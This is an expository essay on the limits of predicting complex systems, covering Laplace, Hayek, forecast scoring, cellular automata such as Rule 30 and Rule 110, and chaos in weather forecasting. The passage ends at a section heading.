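# How far humans can predict the behaviour of complex systems

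## What it means to predict a complex system

A complex system has many parts that act on one another, so studying each part alone and adding up the results cannot show how the whole will behave. Economies, cities, immune systems and the atmosphere are standard examples. People's record at predicting such systems is uneven. Astronomers can time an eclipse centuries ahead to within minutes, whereas economists often miss a recession a few months away. Astronomers' better data and theories account for some of that difference. The systems themselves may account for some of it too, though researchers disagree about how much.

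In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that can do any calculation with these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain". His main example was a comet that Edmond Halley had recognised as the same object seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682. Halley predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would pull it off course, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. It did so in mid-March, a small error for an orbit of 76 years. Laplace thought the path of a single molecule of air was as lawful as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them came from human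 ignorance.

Laplace added that the human mind would always stay "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described. The passage comes near the start of a book about probability, which people use because they lack that intelligence's knowledge. In one of his examples, the probability of the same draw changes with what a person knows. There are three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone who knows only this and is about to draw from urn C should put the chance of black at one third. A person who has learned that urn A holds white balls should put it at one half, and a person who knows the contents of both A and B is certain of the colour.

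Unlike Laplace's intelligence, forecasters may lack the right laws, the exact present state or the power to calculate. They often have a good deal of component-level knowledge, which covers a system's parts and the rules they follow rather than how the whole behaves. For example, a biologist may know very well how one neuron fires but be unable to predict what a brain will do.

### Parts that adapt, and laws that do not suffice

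In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a long review of the field, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) concede that "complex system" has no standard definition, and place such systems between the regularity of a clock and the randomness of a dice roll. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, the computer scientist John Holland (2006) defines a narrower class, complex adaptive systems, which have many components that adapt or learn as they interact. The components all send signals to one another at the same time. Each follows if-then rules, so what it does depends on the signals it gets. Groups of rules combine into blocks that the component can reuse in new situations, and the rules change with experience.

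A market differs from the weather because traders adapt. They may act on a forecast and so make it wrong, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on how air behaves. Traders also change their minds, which makes last year's data a less reliable guide to what they will do. Holland concluded that such systems rarely settle down, so the mathematics of steady states is of little use for studying them. In his view, the old method of studying the parts and adding up their behaviour does not work for these systems.

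Physicists had met the same problem in systems whose parts do not learn. In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson, then at Bell Laboratories, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a small set of fundamental laws, but denied that knowing them enables us to "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe".

Anderson's argument begins with ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. The laws of quantum mechanics apply equally to the pyramid and to the same pyramid turned inside out. The molecule shows this symmetry because the nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens and back about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about forty atoms, never flips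 to its mirror image. The laws are symmetrical at every size, but objects past a certain size no longer show the symmetry. This is called broken symmetry, and its forms can be very hard to predict. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, thirty years before anyone did.

Anderson's argument is about what people can derive, so it does not rule out the intelligence Laplace imagined. Physicists explained superconductivity only after experiments had revealed it. Anderson expected that, in general, analysing a known whole would often be fruitful but synthesis from the parts would be "all but impossible". He also doubted that the simplest cases in physics offer any useful parallel to cultural and biological ones, a caution people often omit when they quote his title.

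### Four things one can predict

A forecaster may want to predict a system's exact course, the odds of each outcome, a general pattern or a bound, so asking whether anyone can predict the system is too vague. For a busy motorway at five in the afternoon, an exact forecast would state which driver brakes, when, and where the queue forms. A forecast of odds might give a 70 percent chance of a jam before six. A pattern forecast would be that when traffic is dense enough, jams form without an accident or roadworks, as waves of stopping and starting. (Xu and colleagues count these "phantom" jams among the puzzles that complexity research has solved.) A bound would be that no lane of human drivers will carry 5,000 cars an hour. An engineer sizing a bridge may need only the bound, but it doesn't help a driver judge whether they will catch a train.

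The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1964 essay, "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", that in some fields people can predict little more than patterns. Physicists can often reproduce the behaviour they care about with a handful of variables, but economies, societies and minds show their characteristic patterns only when a great many variables are involved. Predicting a particular event would require the values of all those variables, which nobody can collect, so a theory of such a field describes the kind of thing that will happen. Hayek's example was the theory of natural selection. Biologists cannot deduce the next species from it, but it still rules some things out, and they would have to give it up if horses began to bear foals with wings. Hayek returned to the point in his 1974 Nobel lecture, saying that the aspects of economic events that people can measure are "necessarily limited".

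Hayek's case rests on missing data. The philosopher Scott Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, finds a second problem implied in it, which is that the theory may be incomplete too, and then even a full set of data would not yield the answer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has applied Hayek's claim to prediction by AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein holds that an AI system will mostly fail to predict what complex systems do because it lacks the data, but grants that with rich enough data it might give an accurate range of probabilities. That is quite a large concession, because accurate probabilities are much more useful than a pattern, and an insurer can run a business on them.

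### Why a gas is easier than a molecule

A whole system is sometimes far easier to predict than any of its parts. In *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) estimate that an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules. Nobody could predict where a given molecule will go after a few collisions. Yet for a fixed amount of gas, pressure times volume is very nearly proportional to temperature. Moving from molecules to pressure is an example of coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer, larger-scale quantities.

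It works because pressure is a total over an enormous number of small pushes. Suppose each of n parts contributes an amount with average μ and standard deviation σ (its typical distance from the average). The total then averages nμ. If the parts are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to nσ², so the standard deviation of the total is σ√n. The fluctuation relative to the total is

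σ√n / nμ = (σ/μ) × 1/√n.

For the number of heads in a single fair coin toss, σ/μ equals 1. A hundred tosses give an average of 50 heads with a standard deviation of 5, or 10 percent of the average. A million tosses give an average of 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, or 0.1 percent. With 10²⁵ independent parts, the standard deviation is about three parts in ten trillion of the average. Averaging many people's judgements reduces error in the same way, to the extent that their errors are independent.

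The rule fails when the parts influence one another. Let every pair of coins have a small correlation ρ. The relative fluctuation becomes

(σ/μ) × √(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)),

and as n grows the first term under the root vanishes while the second stays. With ρ at only 0.01, a million coins fluctuate by 10 percent, about as much as a hundred independent ones, and another million coins would make no difference. Hayek had a version of this complaint about statistics: it copes with large numbers by treating the items it counts as though they had no systematic connection.

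Molecules also influence one another when they collide, but in an ordinary gas that influence dies out over a short distance, so widely separated patches behave almost independently. People who copy what is already popular, however, can pass an influence through a whole population. Interactions can also make a system easier to predict. Atoms in a crystal hold one another in place, so the crystal keeps its shape from day to day. Sornette and Osorio give the example of fluids, where interactions can build large, lasting vortices that make the big movements easier to predict.

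### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens.

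Whether a score of 0.14 is good depends on the baseline, a simple forecast that a better method should beat. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call it uncontroversial that a model can be judged only against the most relevant baseline, and complain that claims of accuracy are rarely tested this way. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning scores 0.21. Skill is the share of the baseline's error that a better forecast removes, so a score of 0.14 in that town means a skill of 1 − 0.14/0.21, or about 0.33. The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast still beats the baseline.

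R² is the equivalent measure for quantities, with the average as the baseline. If four pupils score 40, 50, 60 and 70 in an exam, guessing the average, 55, for each gives squared errors that sum to 500. Predictions of 50, 50, 60 and 60 reduce that sum to 200. R² is then 1 − 200/500 = 0.6, so the predictions account for 60 percent of the variation.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of rain on a hundred days is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 80 of them, and overconfident if it rains on only 60. Calibration alone takes little skill, though, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day. Martin and colleagues mention a model of how widely posts spread on Twitter whose predictions matched the real figures almost perfectly on average, with an R² of about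 0.98, but had an R² of only about 0.34 for individual posts.

### Intrinsic and practical limits

An R² of 0.34 leaves 66% of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be due to a practical limit, which better data or models would remove, and some to an intrinsic limit, which would remain however good the data and models became. Meteorologists make the same distinction. According to an Encyclopedia.pub entry on the atmosphere, intrinsic predictability depends on the flow itself, while practical predictability depends on the models and the methods for feeding observations into them. Chaos, the rapid growth of tiny errors in the starting state, is the best-known source of an intrinsic limit.

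A failed forecast cannot show whether the system is inherently random or the forecaster lacks information. Suppose two machines each have a dial on the front and print numbers. One prints the dial reading plus a truly random number. The other prints the dial reading plus that of a second dial, which jumps about inside a locked case. Someone who sees only the front dials will fit the same model to both machines and get the same R². That model is the best possible for the first machine, but anyone who opened the case could predict the second machine's output exactly. The same ambiguity occurs in real data. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026), a study of electricity supply, warns that a large error does not distinguish an inadequate model from a series that is inherently hard to predict.

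Martin and colleagues give a formula for the intrinsic part. Suppose we knew everything stable and relevant about each item, such as the quality of every song, and grouped together the items that were alike. If F is the share of the total variance in success that remains within the groups, the best R² anyone could reach is 1 − F. F is 1 in roulette and 0 in a contest that quality alone decides. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can form these groups properly, because nobody observes quality directly.

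One way to estimate the limit of predictability is to have a model generate artificial data and measure how well it predicts them, but the estimate may be too low if the model is flawed. A perfect model could do no better on real data than on its own. However, *How to quantify earthquake predictability* (2026) describes "over-performing" models, which do better than their own built-in uncertainty would suggest. The true process can be more predictable than the model implies, and this can partly make up for the model's faults.

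Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, split removable error into three parts: error from the form of the model, from poor measurement of the outcome and from poor measurement of the inputs. The remaining error is chance. They argue that because nobody can tell when the removable error has reached zero, "unpredictable" should always be followed by "with current data and technology". The size of the chance error also depends on what is being predicted. Whether someone will have a child is a different target from when they will have one, and a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

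Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about estimating ceilings, and their reason is practical. If the best method is already close to the ceiling, further work on it wastes money. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) supports them on this. Where the available information barely narrows down the outcome, even the best possible forecast hardly beats the baseline, and a more complex model helps only if the model, rather than the information, was limiting the forecast. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because such ceilings hold for a given body of information. The electricity study, for instance, estimates its ceiling only from past observations of the series. A new kind of measurement could raise that ceiling, much as learning about urn A changes the odds for urn C.

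A single better forecast can refute a supposed intrinsic limit on prediction, but repeated failures don't prove that the limit exists. Proving that requires an argument from the rules of the system. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) reports on theoretical systems whose rules are fully specified but whose future would be unknowable even to Laplace's intelligence. Nobody knows the rules of an economy or of a person's life, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether prediction error keeps falling as they add data.

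## Cellular automata: known rules, unpredictable results

Anyone can know the rule and starting state of an elementary cellular automaton exactly, so only a lack of calculating power can limit a forecaster. An elementary cellular automaton is an endless row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that changes in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives the next colour for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule is named by the number its eight next colours form when read in binary.

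| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start with a single black cell and run Rule 30. The first step gives 111, because 001, 010 and 100 all produce black. For the second step, move along that row and look up each group of three in turn: 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100 give 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The first four steps of two of the rules look like this:

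```
Step     Rule 90        Rule 30
0            1              1
1           101            111
2          10001          11001
3         1010101        1101111
4        100000001      110010001
```

### A formula for Rule 90

Under Rule 90 a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Pascal's triangle of binomial coefficients grows in the same way: each number is the sum of the two above it, and the sum is odd when exactly one of the two is odd. So the black cells at step t are the odd numbers in row t of the triangle, with a white cell between each number and the next. Row 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, where only the ends are odd, and at step 4 only the outermost cells are black. In general, the cell x places to the right of the centre is black at step t if t + x is even and the binomial coefficient

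C(t, k), with k = (t + x)/2,

is odd.

The coefficient C(t, k) may have hundreds of digits, but one can tell whether it is odd without calculating it. It is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in t. For the cell 40 places right of the centre at step 1,000, k is 520, which is 1000001000 in binary, and t is 1111101000. Both 1s in k line up with 1s in t, so the cell is black. This check takes ten comparisons, whereas running the rule takes about a million cell updates. At step one billion, the formula needs 30 comparisons. The formula also works for other starting rows, because one can overlay the patterns that grow from each black cell in the row and colour a cell black wherever an odd number of them overlap.

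Rule 90 sets the new cell to (left XOR right), where XOR means "one or the other but not both". Rule 30 sets it to left XOR (centre OR right). The overlaying trick fails for Rule 30 because of the OR, and nobody knows a formula to replace it. The column of cells straight below the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues to look like a series of coin tosses. The physicist Stephen Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that 500,025,038 of the column's first billion cells are black. That is about 25,000 more than half, which is unremarkable because a billion tosses of a fair coin would typically miss an even split by about 16,000. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* gives the longest run of one colour in the first million cells as 22, compared with about 20 for a fair coin.

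Without running the rule, the best forecast anyone can give for this column's cell at step one trillion is 50 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Someone with enough computing power to run it that far would score 0.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a system without shortcuts "computationally irreducible". In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld define this to mean that finding the automaton's state after t steps requires running it for t steps or doing an equally complex computation. Rule 90 is reducible, since the effort of finding its state grows only with the number of digits in t. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that the definition is somewhat loose. It isn't always clear how to compare the work done by different kinds of computer, and Wolfram allowed that irreducible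 systems may have some "superficial" shortcuts.

Irreducibility means that predicting a system's behaviour can't take much less computation than simulating each step. The starting row still determines every later row, and a fast computer could run an irreducible model well ahead of the slower physical system it describes. Laplace's intelligence could still predict the outcome, because it can do any calculation.

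Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their long-run behaviour. Some settle into a steady state, some produce repeating or nested patterns, some look random, and some produce small structures that move about and interact. He conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. He also argued that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why physicists find complex systems so hard. This is a broad claim to base on experiments with simple programs, and nobody has proved that even Rule 30 is irreducible.

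### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n. The third question is the closest to irreducibility. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates, so even a method that reduced this to n would not disprove Wolfram's conjecture.

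All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a guide on the hobbyist website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, but mathematicians have partial results. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. A cell's colour, its right neighbour's colour and the cell's next colour together determine the colour of its left neighbour, so two adjacent columns determine everything to their left. If both columns repeated, the whole left side would too, which is impossible when the pattern starts from one black cell.

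Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever settles on a single colour if the starting row has a finite, non-zero number of black cells. In Rule 90, by contrast, the centre column stays white for ever if the starting row has only two black cells, one on each side of the centre. Condrey attributes the difference to the OR in Rule 30. It is still unknown whether a column in Rule 30 could end up alternating between black and white, the next simplest case.

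Parts of the Rule 30 pattern are orderly. According to the hobbyist guide, the diagonals alongside the right edge all repeat, and their periods are always powers of 2. But the periods soon become enormous (the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows), and the centre column moves one diagonal further from that edge with every step.

Even if the answer to the first two prize questions is "yes", the column could still have a shortcut. In the Thue–Morse sequence, the nth term is 1 when n has an odd number of 1s in binary. The sequence never becomes periodic and has equal shares of 0s and 1s, yet anyone can find its billionth term in a minute. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) shows that if every starting cell is a fair coin toss, every later cell under Rule 30 is black with a probability of exactly one half. The rule either flips the left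 neighbour's colour or leaves it alone, and flipping a fair coin keeps the odds even if the decision to flip is independent of how the coin landed. But the result also holds for Rule 90, which has a formula, so an even balance of colours is poor evidence that no formula exists.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) provides better evidence. It shows that a machine that computes the nth cell of Rule 30's centre column by reading the binary digits of n one at a time, starting from the last, needs at least 8,191 internal states. A machine of this type needs only two to produce the Thue–Morse sequence. The result rules out only machines of this type with fewer than 8,191 states.

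A billion random-looking cells don't prove that a column will keep looking random. Wolfram found an automaton with four colours whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stops changing. Number theory has a more extreme case. A standard estimate of how many primes lie below n is too high for every n anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some n below 10³¹⁷.

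### Universality and undecidability

Rule 110 produces small structures that travel across a regular background and change one another when they collide. Matthew Cook proved that, with the right starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation a computer can. An automaton that can do this is called universal.

Universality makes some questions about long-run behaviour unanswerable by any general method. The argument goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose a method could always determine whether a given program, run on a given input, would ever stop. Someone could then use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when run on its own text. The new program loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Run on its own text, the new program would stop exactly when it did not stop, which is a contradiction,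 so the method cannot exist.

Mathematicians can translate any program into a starting row for Rule 110 that eventually produces a certain pattern if and only if the program stops. So no method can decide, for every starting row, whether that pattern will ever appear. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about computation.

Undecidability affects only questions about an unlimited future on an unlimited row, and even then many particular starting rows may be easy. Anyone can find the state at step one million by running the rule a million times. A ring of n cells has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must eventually repeat, and then every question about it can be answered, though the repeat may take a long time to arrive. Wolfram found that Rule 30 on small rings repeated after roughly 2^(0.63n) steps. If that trend continued,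 a ring of 100 cells would take about nine billion billion steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, though the difference matters. Rule 110's undecidability is a theorem about all its starting rows taken together, whereas the irreducibility Wolfram attributes to Rule 30 is a conjecture about how much work it takes to reach step t from one particular start. Nobody has shown that Rule 30 is universal. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021) reports a search for other automata that Rule 30 could imitate when blocks of 2 to 11 cells are treated as single cells. The search found only trivial automata with one state.

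### When assumptions about shortcuts fail

Computer scientists can prove that some computations have no large shortcut. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns did so in 1965 for problems constructed for the purpose. For most problems that people care about, the belief that no shortcut exists rests on unproved assumptions. Running an automaton backwards is one example. Condrey cites a 1987 result that, for a certain nearest-neighbour automaton, it is "NP-complete" to decide whether a given stretch of K cells could have arisen after K steps. Roughly, a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but they have not proved it.

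In 3-SAT, another of these puzzles, the task is to find out whether any set of values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the assumption that, in the worst cases, every method must take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had long used it to argue that other problems were hard too. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, and a model at a rival company, Anthropic, found its own refutation. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math*, lists another OpenAI result from the same month, a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than n log n steps, which many had thought was the minimum.

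This weakens the argument that forty years of failed searches show Rule 30 can't have a shortcut, but it doesn't provide a shortcut.

### Israeli and Goldenfeld's reply

Even if Wolfram is right that there is no shortcut to predicting the fine detail of most complex automata, physicists rarely want that detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, therefore looked for coarse-grained versions of all 256 rules, much as a weather model assigns one temperature to a whole block of air.

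They first divide the row into blocks of N cells. A cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step, so after N steps a block's contents depend only on that block and the blocks on either side. Running the rule for N steps on every possible set of three adjacent blocks gives a complete table of how blocks change, with no information lost. They then replace each block with a label, using fewer labels than there are possible blocks, which discards some detail.

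The labels must then follow a rule of their own. If two sets of three blocks have the same labels, the blocks they produce must have the same label too. Writing f for N steps of the original rule, P for the labelling and g for the new rule, the requirement is

P(f(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for all blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃. When it holds, running the original and then labelling gives exactly the same result as labelling first and running the simpler rule. There is no approximation. When it fails, they try another labelling or another block size.

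Rule 146, which looks random, shows how this can work. It turns a cell black only for the combinations 111, 100 and 001. One can group the cells into blocks of three and label a block black only if all three cells are black. Three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is therefore solid black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were solid black before, so the labels follow Rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both neighbours were black. For the same reason, a run of 101 black cells will shrink to exactly 3 after 49 steps, whatever surrounds it. Changing a few cells elsewhere may alter the fine pattern over an ever-wider area, but the labels stay the same unless the change makes or breaks a solid block.

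Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and labelled each block with the number of cars in it (zero, one or two). These labels change according to their own rule, which describes jams, empty road and free-flowing traffic without following any particular car.

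The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that larger blocks would work for these rules, but that they lacked the computing power to find them. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow searched for every way of turning one elementary rule into another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new cases, but none for the 16 failures, and left open whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* cites a 2015 study by Witold Dzwinel and Krzysztof Magiera that seems to narrow the failures to Rules 30 and 45 and their variants.

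Rule 110 is among the successes, even though it is universal, because the sequence 01010 can never arise under it. Under Rule 110 a white cell comes only from 111, 100 or 000, and working through the possibilities shows that 010 can come only from 11100. For 01010 to appear, the first three cells would need 11100 above them, and so would the last three. These two stretches overlap in three cells, which would have to be both 100 and 111. So if we label a block of five cells black when it is 01010 and white otherwise, every label is white from the first coarse step onwards, whatever the starting row. The labels therefore follow Rule 0, which turns everything white.

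This is a true prediction about a system with undecidable questions, but it is only a bound of the kind Hayek described, which rules out one thing and leaves nearly everything else open. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves qualify the prediction with "however trivial". Sornette and Osorio go too far when they say Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" at the right scale and compare this to the gas law. The gas law gives the pressure, but the labels here don't predict where Rule 110's moving structures will go.

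Israeli and Goldenfeld give a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. If its cells are grouped into blocks of two and each block is given one of four labels, the labels never change, so one can predict where three kinds of lasting structure will be at any future time. However, Albert and Culik left part of the rule table blank, and the result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in.

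They also argue that almost every automaton has some coarse description at a large enough scale. The table for large blocks is enormous but follows from a short rule, so it must be full of regularities. They tested random rules in batches of 10,000, and the share with at least one block that can never arise approached 100 percent as block size increased. They could not prove the general claim, and such a block guarantees only the trivial kind of prediction that works for Rule 110.

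### A neural network whose weights are all known

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, using fixed numbers called weights that are set during training. Anyone with the weights can find the output for any input by running the network. One run takes a known, finite amount of arithmetic, so undecidability doesn't arise. A language model is a little more like an automaton, because it produces text piece by piece and takes each piece as input for the next. There may be no quicker way to find out what will be on page fifty of its output than to generate the first forty-nine pages, but nobody has proved this.

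It is much harder to find out whether any input would produce a certain output. One can build a small network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs solve a given 3-SAT puzzle, so a fast method that worked for every network would also solve 3-SAT fast. As of October 2026, known algorithms solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but nobody knows whether there is a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size. This applies to the worst cases, and the networks people train may be easier.

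A network could have a useful coarse description even if its detailed behaviour were irreducible. But Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. Eight binary digits specify Rule 110, whereas a large network has billions of weights, so their argument does not establish that the network's large-scale behaviour is simple. Researchers have to look for regularities in each network, and such a search can fail even for a system as simple as Rule 30, which fits in one row of a table.

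## Weather forecasts and the limit set by chaos

Weather forecasters never know the exact starting state of the atmosphere, unlike someone running Rule 30. This is a bigger difficulty than the laws, because the Navier–Stokes equations describe how air flows and other equations cover heat and moisture. To use these equations, forecasters divide the atmosphere into gridboxes, about 10 kilometres across in the best global models, and enter an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. A computer calculates how these values will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The starting estimate always contains errors, because instruments are imperfect and there are gaps between them. How far ahead anyone can forecast depends on how fast those errors grow.

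### How errors double

In 1963 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a model of three equations in which two almost identical starting states soon lead to quite different futures. This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the defining feature of chaos. While an error is small, it grows on average as

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d),

where e₀ is the error at the start, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. If a forecast stops being useful once its error reaches E, the forecast horizon is

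T = d × log₂(E/e₀).

Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every three days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 4 degrees. An initial error of half a degree reaches that limit after three doublings, so the forecast lasts nine days. Halving the initial error to a quarter of a degree adds one more doubling, or three days. Extending the forecast to eighteen days, twice the original length, would require an initial error eight times smaller than half a degree. Making it a thousand times smaller would add only about a month to the original nine days.

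Lorenz (1972) estimated in *Predictability*, his talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, that errors in large weather patterns double in about three days. Meteorologists can't run the real atmosphere twice to measure this, so they run a computer model twice from slightly different starting states and treat the gap between the runs as the forecast error. According to Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, errors doubled in four days in early simple models and in two to four days in larger ones. The growth slows as the errors get bigger, and it stops when the forecast is no closer to the truth than a realistic weather map picked at random.

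This kind of chaos sets no final limit on how far ahead people can forecast, but longer forecasts require smaller initial errors. Lorenz thought that if this chaos were the only obstacle, people could hope for good forecasts several weeks ahead.

### Errors that climb from small scales to large

Lorenz had published a more pessimistic argument in 1969. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less, and *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) puts the doubling time for structures such as thunderstorms at a few minutes. These small errors matter to a five-day forecast mainly because they spread to larger scales. A misplaced thunderstorm heats and stirs the wrong patch of air, which changes the winds around it and eventually the larger weather system. Lorenz estimated that after a day or so, small-scale errors cause large-scale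 errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. These then double every three days, just as an error in the original large-scale observations would.

The climate physicist Tim Palmer gives a simple version of the argument. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, imagines a model with perfect observations whose forecasts are good for seven days. Its only fault is that it treats the air inside each gridbox as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes confines this fault to smaller scales. If errors grow twice as fast there, the finer model gains only 3.5 days, and the next halving gains 1.75. However many times one halves the boxes, the horizon never passes

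7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Ten halvings would shrink a 10-kilometre gridbox to about 10 metres and bring the horizon to 13.99 days.

The factor of one half is only an illustration. A derivation from the theory of turbulence appears in an earlier article by Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so that a large k means small eddies. In three-dimensional turbulence, the energy at k is proportional to k^(−5/3), which makes the typical speed u of an eddy proportional to k^(−1/3). Palmer assumes that the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as wide is proportional to the time an eddy takes to turn over, which is its size divided by its speed:

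τ ∝ 1/(k × u) ∝ k^(−2/3).

Halving the size of the eddies doubles k, and so multiplies τ by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last step up to the large scale takes a time τ₀, the whole climb takes at most

τ₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7 τ₀,

however small the eddies in which the error began.

The sum is finite only because errors grow faster at smaller scales. If every step took the same time, each halving would add the same amount of time to the forecast, as in the simple doubling formula. Palmer notes that the argument does not work for two-dimensional flow, which is a problem for Lorenz's model. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to that model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with the k^(−5/3) energy law. Meteorologists accept the theory more readily than the model Lorenz used to support it.

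Lorenz wrote in 1969 that in such a system, the time before two similar states become entirely different "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) describes this as a more severe form of unpredictability than ordinary sensitive dependence. Palmer named it "the real butterfly effect", and some physicists call it spontaneous stochasticity. Laplace's intelligence could still predict the weather, but only because it knows the initial state exactly.

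Many popular accounts overstate how certain it is that the real atmosphere behaves this way. In 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, a question related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) finds evidence for the limit in simulations and operational forecasts, but only for disturbances much larger than those the air's viscosity damps out, and it describes the effect as intermittent. There is also some evidence from real fluids. *Using analogues* identifies nearly matching moments in a laboratory recording of turbulent flow, tracks how they diverge, and finds the stages of error growth that Lorenz had expected.

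A real butterfly is probably too small to affect the weather. The meteorologist R. A. Pielke and two colleagues argue in *Butterfly effects*, published in Physics Today, that friction between molecules dominates at that scale, so a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas. Lorenz had left the question open, partly because a disturbance might never cross the equator. He also proposed that small disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur over the years, and can at most change when they occur.

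### The two-week figure

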